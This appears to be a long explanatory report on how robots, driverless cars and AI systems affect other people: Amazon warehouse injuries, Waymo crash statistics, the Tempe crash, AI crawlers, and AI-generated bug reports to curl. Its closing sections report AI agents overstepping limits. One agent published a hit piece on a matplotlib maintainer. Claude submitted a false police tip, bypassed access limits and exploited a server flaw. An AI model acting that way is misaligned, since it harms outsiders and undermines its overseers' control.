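Reveal obtained internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2019. It counted an injury as serious if the worker needed days off or restrictions on the job. Amazon's warehouses had 14,000 serious injuries in 2019, or 7.7 per 100 employees, nearly double the latest industry average. The rate had risen by a third since 2016. The rate was more than 50 per cent higher at sites with robots than at sites without them in the most common type of warehouse, which ships small and medium-sized items.

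Anway reports that a separate analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 per cent above the rate at other sites. The coalition campaigns against Amazon's practices, but its figures closely match Reveal's, which came from Amazon's own records.

Amazon replied that robots made jobs "safer and more efficient", and it disputed the figures. According to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020), the company objected to Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said the recovery time it gives workers had inflated the numbers. Executives told senators and reporters that Amazon had begun recording injuries much more thoroughly in 2016 and that other companies left many out.

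Better record-keeping could explain part of the gap between Amazon and other companies. Amazon's records had been poor before 2016, and in 2015 OSHA found that a New Jersey warehouse had failed to record more than two dozen injuries. But better record-keeping doesn't easily explain a gap between Amazon's own warehouses, unless the robotic ones kept better records than the rest. It also fits a single jump around 2016 better than a rise every year until 2019.

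Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The study covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Non-severe injuries rose most during busy periods such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. The researchers also read thousands of posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites often found the job less exhausting, but described targets two or three times as high and tasks so repetitive that some "zone out".

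The working paper of the same title, by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), lists its design as "difference-in-differences-in-differences", which compares changes instead of simple averages. In an invented example, injuries per 100 workers rise by 3 at robotic sites during a busy month and by 1 at other sites. The extra 2 can't be due to robotic sites always having been more dangerous, because that would affect quiet months too. But it could be due to robotic sites hiring more temporary staff when they are busy. If jobs that robots don't affect show an extra rise of 0.5 at those sites, subtracting it leaves 1.5. This third comparison removes some causes that the first two would miss, but something else may still have changed only in the jobs and places where the robots were.

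### Why the Amazon findings conflict

The two studies defined their terms differently, so "fewer severe injuries" and "more serious injuries" may not be conflicting results. Burtch and colleagues counted an injury as severe if it made someone miss work. Sprains and strains that led to lighter duties counted as non-severe, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*. Reveal counted both kinds of injury as serious.

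| | Worker misses work | Worker moves to lighter or restricted duties | Result at robotic sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal, "serious" | Included | Included | More than 50% higher |
| Burtch and colleagues, "severe" | Included | Not included | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues, "non-severe" | Not included | Included | 77% higher |

Suppose a warehouse without robots has 100 injuries, of which 25 make people miss work and 75 lead to lighter duties. With robots, the first group falls by 40 per cent to 15 and the second rises by 77 per cent to about 133. The total is about 148, close to the 50 per cent increase that Reveal found. It would fall only if about two-thirds or more of the original injuries had made people miss work. The split of 25 and 75 is invented, and the estimates come from different methods, so the example shows that both studies could be right but doesn't prove that they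 agree.

Whether an injury is recorded as severe also depends partly on managers. Someone with a strained back may stay at home, or may come in and do an easier job if managers have one to give. If robotic warehouses had more easy jobs, the same strained back would count as severe at an older site and non-severe at a robotic one. Recorded severe injuries would then fall and non-severe ones would rise, even if nobody was safer.

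Non-severe injuries are also not always minor. Candace Dixon, whose case Anway describes, filled robot-carried racks at a Californian warehouse and had to scan an item every 11 seconds. After about two months and nearly 100,000 items, she had bulging discs and chronic pain and was largely unable to work. Her injury would probably have counted as severe in the end, but a strain like hers can at first require only lighter duties.

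Reveal compared warehouses of the same type, but the robotic sites may also have had newer staff, longer overtime or busier seasons, which could have affected their injury rates. Amazon's safety team blamed an increase in injuries before Prime Day 2019 partly on overtime and on the 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers joining each robotic site in one region. At a warehouse in Tracy, California, the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived, but Amazon changed its record-keeping during those years, which may explain some of the increase.

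The robots probably did cause more strain injuries, because the studies agree on this and faster repetition is a plausible reason. It is less certain that they also prevented many of the worst injuries, since that result depends more on how managers classified each case. The evidence is also getting old. In 2023 Amazon was testing a newer system, Sequoia, with a workstation meant to reduce bending and reaching (Retail Brew, *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure*, 2023). In March 2024 the company announced that its injury rate had fallen, and Fanger replied in *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (2024) that it was still the highest in the industry. Both claims could be true, but neither shows how much the new robots affected the rate.

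### Industrial robots, regions and humanoids

Studies of whole regions have found more favourable results. In Germany, more exposure to industrial robots reduced the risk of reporting a disability by 5 per cent and exposure to physically intensive tasks by 4 per cent, according to a 2022 working paper summarised in Dinerstein's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health*. The working paper found no significant effect on mental burden.

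These robots mostly do heavy manufacturing work, such as welding and lifting, and many of them replace the worker at that task. Amazon's robots instead bring more work to people who are still there. The two kinds of study also count different people. The researchers suggest that their results partly reflect a shift of jobs from manufacturing to services. A region can therefore have fewer injuries partly because fewer people do dangerous work, even if nothing improves for those who still work beside the machines.

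Humanoid robots are too new to appear in any of these records. Layne's count stops in 2017 and the Amazon studies in 2020. Some older safety methods will be hard to apply to humanoids. Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody. Fences would prevent that, but they would also remove much of the reason for having a robot that can use the same doors and tools as people. A demonstration of a humanoid doing its task well also gives little evidence of how it affects the job of the person next to it. To find out, researchers would need to record injuries, targets and rest before and after the robot arrives, as Argote and colleagues did with opinions.

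### What workers could negotiate

The workers in these studies had very little say. At the metalworking plant, management announced the robot a year ahead and held an open house, but didn't ask workers whether to install it, where to put it or who should run it. The workers thought they should have only a little influence over whether it was installed and who ran it, and none over where it was put. Management raised the operator's job grade, but workers thought the new pay was still too low.

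Sigma's warehouses were non-union too, and senior managers decided where to put robots without using any criteria from workers. Managers said nobody lost their job when the robots arrived, and company records support this. Kowalski notes that the United States has no general rule requiring employers to involve workers in such decisions.

In 2015, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, recommended that Amazon add an extra rest break and move workers between jobs during the day at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey. By 2020, Amazon had not done either across its network. It had tested job rotation at some sites and reported that this reduced injuries, but half of the test sites stopped rotating workers during the week of Prime Day in 2019, when sales were highest and injuries peaked. In another trial, Amazon blocked off the highest and lowest shelves so that workers would bend and reach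 less. Five of the six warehouses suspended that trial before Prime Day.

Reveal read dozens of safety proposals in Amazon's internal reports from 2018 and 2019, and none included lower quotas. Austin Wendt, who ran a first-aid clinic at one of the warehouses, thought lower quotas would have helped most. But Amazon would have lost some of the speed it had bought the robots for.

These cases don't show what a union could win, because the two workplaces studied in most detail had no union and the Amazon records cover the company's decisions, not negotiations. A union might bargain over the number of items per hour, the length of breaks and how often people rotate between jobs, all of which an employer can change without modifying the robot. Anway argues that workers should be involved while engineers are still designing the system. Workers could then object to a workstation that confines someone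 to a few feet of floor before the company has paid for hundreds of them.

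## Crash statistics and investigations of driverless cars

Researchers who studied Amazon's warehouses disagreed partly because they counted injuries differently, and crashes are also counted differently for driverless cars and human drivers. Until 2025, American operators of driverless cars had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A raw count therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are. Once researchers correct for this, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, which is the best evidence so far that people can benefit from living with these machines.

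### The insurance institute's comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal government for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded any that happened on private land or while a person was driving, and any that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

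For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Waymo was the only company that published its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The human figure excludes freeways, which Waymo did not yet use without a driver. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Nobody recorded whether seven other Waymo crashes caused injuries, but even if all seven had, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 72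 per cent lower.

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Their decisions also roughly matched police involvement, which Waymo's reports mentioned in 68 per cent of the crashes marked "yes" and 16 per cent of those marked "no".

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
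|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it is based on only two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48 per cent lower than the human rate, and with three it would have been 55 per cent higher. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage. The human rate there includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, where crashes are probably more common.

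The institute's data show no sign that Waymo cars cause crashes by braking abruptly in front of people, which a cautious car could do even if it had few crashes of its own. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended each other, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Fifty million miles is too few to conclude much about the risk to people outside the car. Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. At the human rate, it would have had about four with pedestrians and two or three with cyclists.

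Waymo publishes figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, 93 per cent fewer than the 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Nine injured a cyclist, 86 per cent fewer than the 65 expected. These figures replace those in a paper covering 56.7 million miles, which reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

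The comparison group is everyone who drives in those areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they greatly affect the expected number of crashes.

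As a rough check, the institute's human crash rates, which include neither adjustment, would predict about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes are still far below 23, but its nine cyclist crashes are not far enough below 14 to rule out chance. This check probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the institute's rates include suburbs where fewer people walk or cycle. The benefit to pedestrians therefore seems solid, and the benefit to cyclists likely but less certain.

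These rates are per mile driven, not per crossing, so they leave out waiting and detours. They would also fall if people kept out of the cars' way, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 7 against 93, especially since people in the pizza game stepped out more often when they knew a car would stop.

### Empty cars and extra miles

In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, the car was empty, so it had no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect of empty cars across all the companies that file federal reports. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. This makes the 81 per cent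 figure for injury crashes a weaker measure of driving skill, but it does not affect the 68 per cent figure for all crashes and has little effect on the pedestrian figures.

A crash in an empty car is still better than one that hurts a passenger, but empty cars add traffic. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymo cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Shavell's point about activity levels applies here. With a crash rate 68 per cent lower, robotaxis would have to drive about three times as far as the cars they replaced to have as many crashes. That seems unlikely, but congestion would get worse long before then.

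### When the total falls but pedestrian deaths rise

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argue that reducing total road deaths is not enough to make driverless cars safe. They give the hypothetical example of a technology that halves all road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed.

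Suppose that 1,000 people die on the roads each year, 200 of them pedestrians, and that after driverless cars are introduced 500 die, 400 of them pedestrians. The fall of 500 in the total hides a rise of 200 in pedestrian deaths, because deaths among other people, mostly in vehicles, have fallen by 700. Many of the pedestrians killed would have gained nothing from the cars. On Fletcher's theory they would have a strong complaint, because the risk they bear has grown while the risk they impose has not.

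Koopman and Widen therefore want engineers to treat safety as a set of limits that a vehicle has to meet. One limit is that total deaths fall, and another might be that no group's risk rises sharply. But if the second limit were absolute, it would rule out a technology that saves 500 lives a year. It would be more sensible to use it to make companies change the design, for instance so that cars drive more slowly near pedestrians, even if total deaths then fell by somewhat less than half. Koopman and Widen's definitions don't settle the hard question of how many extra deaths to accept in order to enforce such a limit.

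Waymo reports that injury crashes fell by 82 per cent overall and by 93 per cent for pedestrians. Its injury record so far therefore does not match the hypothetical, since pedestrians did better than average. There is much less evidence about deaths. Human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in the institute's 50 million miles, so the absence of any for Waymo is little evidence of a lower death rate.

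### The Tempe crash of 2018

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, published its report on the crash in 2019.

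Herzberg was not at a crosswalk, and Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross elsewhere. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have predicted that she would cross there.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
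| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, at first as a stationary one |
| 1.5 | It switched back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, the car began to slow down and an alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

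The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, so it was roughly 110 metres away when the radar first detected Herzberg. With the half-second delay and firm braking from the earlier stopping-distance example, it could have stopped in about 38 metres. Herzberg was far enough away that a cautious automated car could have stopped in time, unlike someone who steps out just ahead of a car.

The safety board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators, Arizona's lack of oversight, and Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years'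 probation.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people in the operator's position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. Unlike a car's crumple zone, a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it.

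Tempe fits her idea only partly. The operator's main job was to watch the road, and she could probably have stopped the car if she had been doing it. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars and written software that didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one who faced criminal charges.

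Some of the blame also fell on Herzberg. She had no role in running the car, but the investigators counted her crossing outside a crosswalk as part of the cause. Jaywalking rules placed a similar burden on pedestrians in the 1920s.

Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel. When one needs guidance, a remote assistant in an office may provide it. US Senator Markey (2026) told the federal safety regulator that companies' standards and qualifications for these workers vary widely.

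### School buses in Austin

An incident with a school bus shows how a remote assistant could become a moral crumple zone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

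Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, in violation of Texas law. There was no crash, and the investigators haven't yet determined a cause. The assistant gave a wrong answer, but Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer from someone in another state could override a car that had already stopped correctly.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo failed to stop properly for a school bus in Georgia. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five in November that it said came after Waymo's software updates. NPR (2025)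 reported that in one case a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Scheduling would have kept the cars away from the children, as it kept the airport cleaners' robots away from passengers. TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused. In December, Waymo instead recalled 3,067 vehicles. A recall of driverless cars can consist of only a software update.

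The recall may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had fixed the fault in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count of how many stopped buses its cars met and how many they passed.

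The violations would affect a crash rate only if a car hit someone, but until the fault is fixed, children and bus drivers have to watch for a car that may stop and then start moving again. The district also had to collect the video and write to Waymo, which the company's own testing should have made unnecessary.

### Blocked emergency crews and a power cut

A driverless car that freezes in traffic may block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen cite 74 cases of robotaxi interference that San Francisco's fire department had reported by August 2023. Nobody showed conclusively that any of them had harmed a person, but they delayed crews and distracted them from the emergency. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the city's busiest emergency services.

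The problem continued as fleets grew. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* described cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo, which was already running driverless cars in 11 American cities, as the obvious target. Woodard's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (2026) reported that in November a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

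A fault can also affect a whole fleet at once. Koopman and Widen asked in 2024 what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic signals, and Waymo cars blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in 2025. Cars running the same software may all stop for the same reason when the signals are out, whereas human drivers will make different mistakes. A crash rate averaged over millions of miles does not measure how much disruption a fleet can cause in one evening.

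### What the law requires

The United States has no federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. NHTSA's existing standards cover parts such as brakes, mirrors and lights, and in July 2026 the agency said it had only begun to develop standards for driving performance. For now, it mainly acts after problems appear, by investigating a pattern of incidents and seeking a recall.

Industry standards leave some gaps too. ISO 26262, which covers electronic and software faults, defines harm as physical injury to people. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design can't cope with the road. Under UL 4600, a company makes a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough. Koopman and Widen say UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment, but they want all such standards to cover wider harm to the public, such as a stalled car that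 blocks an ambulance.

States have moved faster. Texas now requires companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California now lets police cite a car without a driver. Companies there must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and crews can electronically order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area, according to TechYes' *California driverless vehicles traffic tickets*.

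California will also fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). That limit is generous, since a five-minute delay can be fatal if someone's heart has stopped. The electronic orders should help more because they can keep cars away before any crew is blocked. The cars then do most of the adapting, although a crew on its way to a fire still has to send the order.

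## Reports of AI agents making work for outsiders

A fire crew that has to order a driverless car out of the way is doing work that the car's operator created. People who run websites and software projects also get work that others created, and since about 2025 much of it has come from AI. Some comes from AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps by acting on websites, software or other services. Some also comes from people who use AI to write far more than they could on their own.

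The work takes four main forms. Automated visitors load a site's servers with traffic. People who maintain software projects have to check the AI-written bug reports and code they receive. Agents sometimes do things nobody requested, such as submitting a form, and the recipient has to deal with the result. When AI finds a real flaw in a program, somebody has to repair it.

### Traffic and the defences against it

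The best-measured traffic comes from crawlers, which are not agents. A crawler copies web pages in bulk, often to train an AI model, while an agent visits a page to do a task somebody gave it. A site owner may not mind an agent that reads one page but object strongly to a crawler that copies a million.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, also runs Wikimedia Commons, a free library of 144 million images, videos and other files. Figures the foundation published in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) show that the bandwidth used to download such files has grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. Mueller and colleagues attribute the growth largely to programs that collect images for AI models.

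Bots account for at least 65 per cent of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic but only about 35 per cent of its page views, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). On those figures, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. Large sites keep copies of popular pages on servers near their readers, which makes those pages cheap to deliver. A crawler that goes through a whole site also requests pages that hardly anyone visits, which have to come from the main data centres.

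Crawlers also take up staff time. *Robots all the way down*, by jsr6720, quotes a passage about the "constant disruption" that Wikimedia's engineers face because they have to block crawlers before readers notice a problem. Slides from the Wikimedia Foundation show that crawlers also visit its bug tracker and code review site, which are mainly tools for the people who build Wikipedia. The same slides give the foundation's mission as spreading free educational content around the world, so copying is part of what Wikimedia wants. It objects to the burden that the crawlers' methods place on it.

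A site can list the pages it wants crawlers to avoid in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. In a post called "Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face", Drew DeVault, the founder of the software-hosting site SourceHut, complained that they did. Some companies have sued, but Techdirt points out that lawsuits aren't practical for open-source projects, which give their software away.

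Stronger defences also affect human visitors. A site can block any internet address that sends too many requests, but this can shut out a whole university if everyone there shares one address. It can also make each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before a page appears. In a hypothetical example, a puzzle takes two seconds, a crawler has to solve one for each of a million pages, and 100,000 people a day solve one each. The crawler needs about 23 days of computing time, which makes bulk copying more expensive, but the human visitors together lose about 56 hours a day. People with old phones wait longer. The real delay is harder to measure than bandwidth because it happens on visitors' own devices.

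Blocking all automated visitors would also block the agents of people who have a good reason to use one, such as those who find the site hard to use themselves.

### curl and its bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and most phones, cars and televisions contain a copy. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago, works on it full-time with a small team. For years curl paid a bounty to people who reported real security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more reports that AI had written about flaws that didn't exist.

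Stenberg tried several defences, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He made people declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In LWN's account, the real problem was people, because AI had made reports easy to write and the bounty gave them a reason to try. curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

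The nonsense then largely stopped, but the team's workload grew. The number of reports doubled again, and about 15 or 16 per cent of them described a confirmed vulnerability, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of the same post. The team therefore reads six or seven reports for each vulnerability it confirms. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

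Ending the bounty probably discouraged people who only wanted the money, but AI models had also improved. On one academic test, models found under 20 per cent of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, told Stenberg in an informal online poll that they saw the same trend. That suggests better models were the main cause, since ending curl's bounty could hardly have affected all those projects.

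A good report takes longer to handle than a bad one. The team has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg usually worked about 50 hours a week, but by May he was working longer than ever before, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. Contributors had to wait too, and in June he apologised to them because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*).

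He could not ignore the reports, because many of the flaws were real and some companies pay for support. The CVE system, which gives vulnerabilities public ID numbers, also allows appeals, so if the curl project refuses to number a real flaw, someone else will.

In July curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) describes an almost immediate sense of relief. The maintainers went back to reviewing new features and tidying the documentation, and several other projects took a break too. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the pause, which might have persuaded worried companies to sign up, but none did. He took this to mean that companies weren't worried. They may also have been used to getting curl's security work for free.

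He wrote in August that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited from the pause, though he would be surprised if they had. The risk became clearer on 15 September, when a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. In rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run code on somebody's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had arrived in early July, it might have waited until August.

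Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and his other posts from that autumn that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each of these flaws. Some of the burden has therefore moved from the maintainers to curl's users, although serious flaws stay private until there is a fix.

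At the end of October, curl also joined OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's models search open-source software for flaws. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg submitted the reports to the project's public tracker over several days to spread the load on his colleagues.

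Of the 45 reports, about 11 per cent were right about a security problem, and 41, or 91 per cent, pointed to something worth fixing in the program. But many of the bugs depended on combinations of settings that no real user was likely to try, and Stenberg wrote that curl might leave the service if the findings stayed this trivial. Leaving would only partly reduce the work, because he expected other people with AI tools to find and report the same bugs.

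AI tools have also brought large benefits to curl, where several of them led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the eight to ten months up to May 2026. Stenberg objects when people tell him to ignore "the slop", because the reports are now usually accurate and ignoring a real vulnerability would leave users exposed.

Stenberg's complaint is more about how people divide the work. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and a guide for people who report flaws, he points out that a project has few maintainers but an almost unlimited number of people who can send it reports. If a report doesn't include a reproducer, a short program that makes the flaw happen, the maintainers have to write one. A sender using AI can often produce it with "just a prompt or two". AI-written reports also run to hundreds of lines, so Stenberg asks senders to write the first paragraph themselves, which takes them a few minutes and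 saves the team much more time.

### The matplotlib dispute

At curl, people usually decided to send the reports, even when AI wrote them. In February 2026 an agent seems to have acted more independently when it offered code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", for a small possible speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the agent's request to add the code. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

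PC Gamer reports that the task was open only to human contributors and that matplotlib's volunteers were already dealing with a large amount of AI-generated code. Projects usually leave easy tasks for beginners so that they can learn how to contribute. If an agent does the task, the project gets slightly faster code but no new contributor. The agent wrote that Shambaugh had closed its request "not because it was wrong". Even if its code was good, he had a sensible reason to refuse it.

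Closing the request was routine, but the blog post was unusual. In a passage that jmason (2026) quotes, Shambaugh wrote that the episode was about much more than software. He thought a person who found the post by searching for his name would probably be confused, but he hoped they would ask him about it or look up the original exchange. He was less sure what another AI agent would do with it, such as one an employer used to check job applicants.

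The dispute then created more work for Shambaugh. The news site Ars Technica published an article containing quotations he had never said or written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. His site blocks AI systems from copying it, and he had spent some time trying to turn the block off but couldn't work out how. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, he guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page. If he is right, this was another drawback of defending a site against crawlers.

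It isn't certain how much the agent decided for itself. 404 Media calls it an "alleged AI agent" and points out that people had often posed as AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Somebody may have told this agent to write the post. That would affect who deserves the blame, though Shambaugh would have had the same work either way.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

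The police learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That delay includes the time Anthropic took to find the tip and then report it. The police then searched the site's records and found the tip marked as spam, so it had never reached an investigator. They were still angry that nobody had told them for months, Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. They pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

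The spam marking prevented most of the harm, but the police would be unwise to rely on it. A filter strict enough to catch every well-written false tip would probably discard some real ones, possibly including one that would have solved a murder.

Anthropic disclosed the tip in a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The review describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed limits on its access, or used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considers the real-world impact minimal.

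Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid revealing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outsiders therefore can't ask most of them whether "minimal" is accurate. The organisations may have had to check their records, as the Philadelphia police did, and some may have had to fix whatever had let Claude in.

The company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A delivery robot that stops when it finds no permitted route has the opposite fault. An agent that stops mainly inconveniences the person who gave it the task. A deployer that cares mostly about finished tasks therefore has a reason to prefer an agent that carries on, even though it can create work for somebody who never asked for it.

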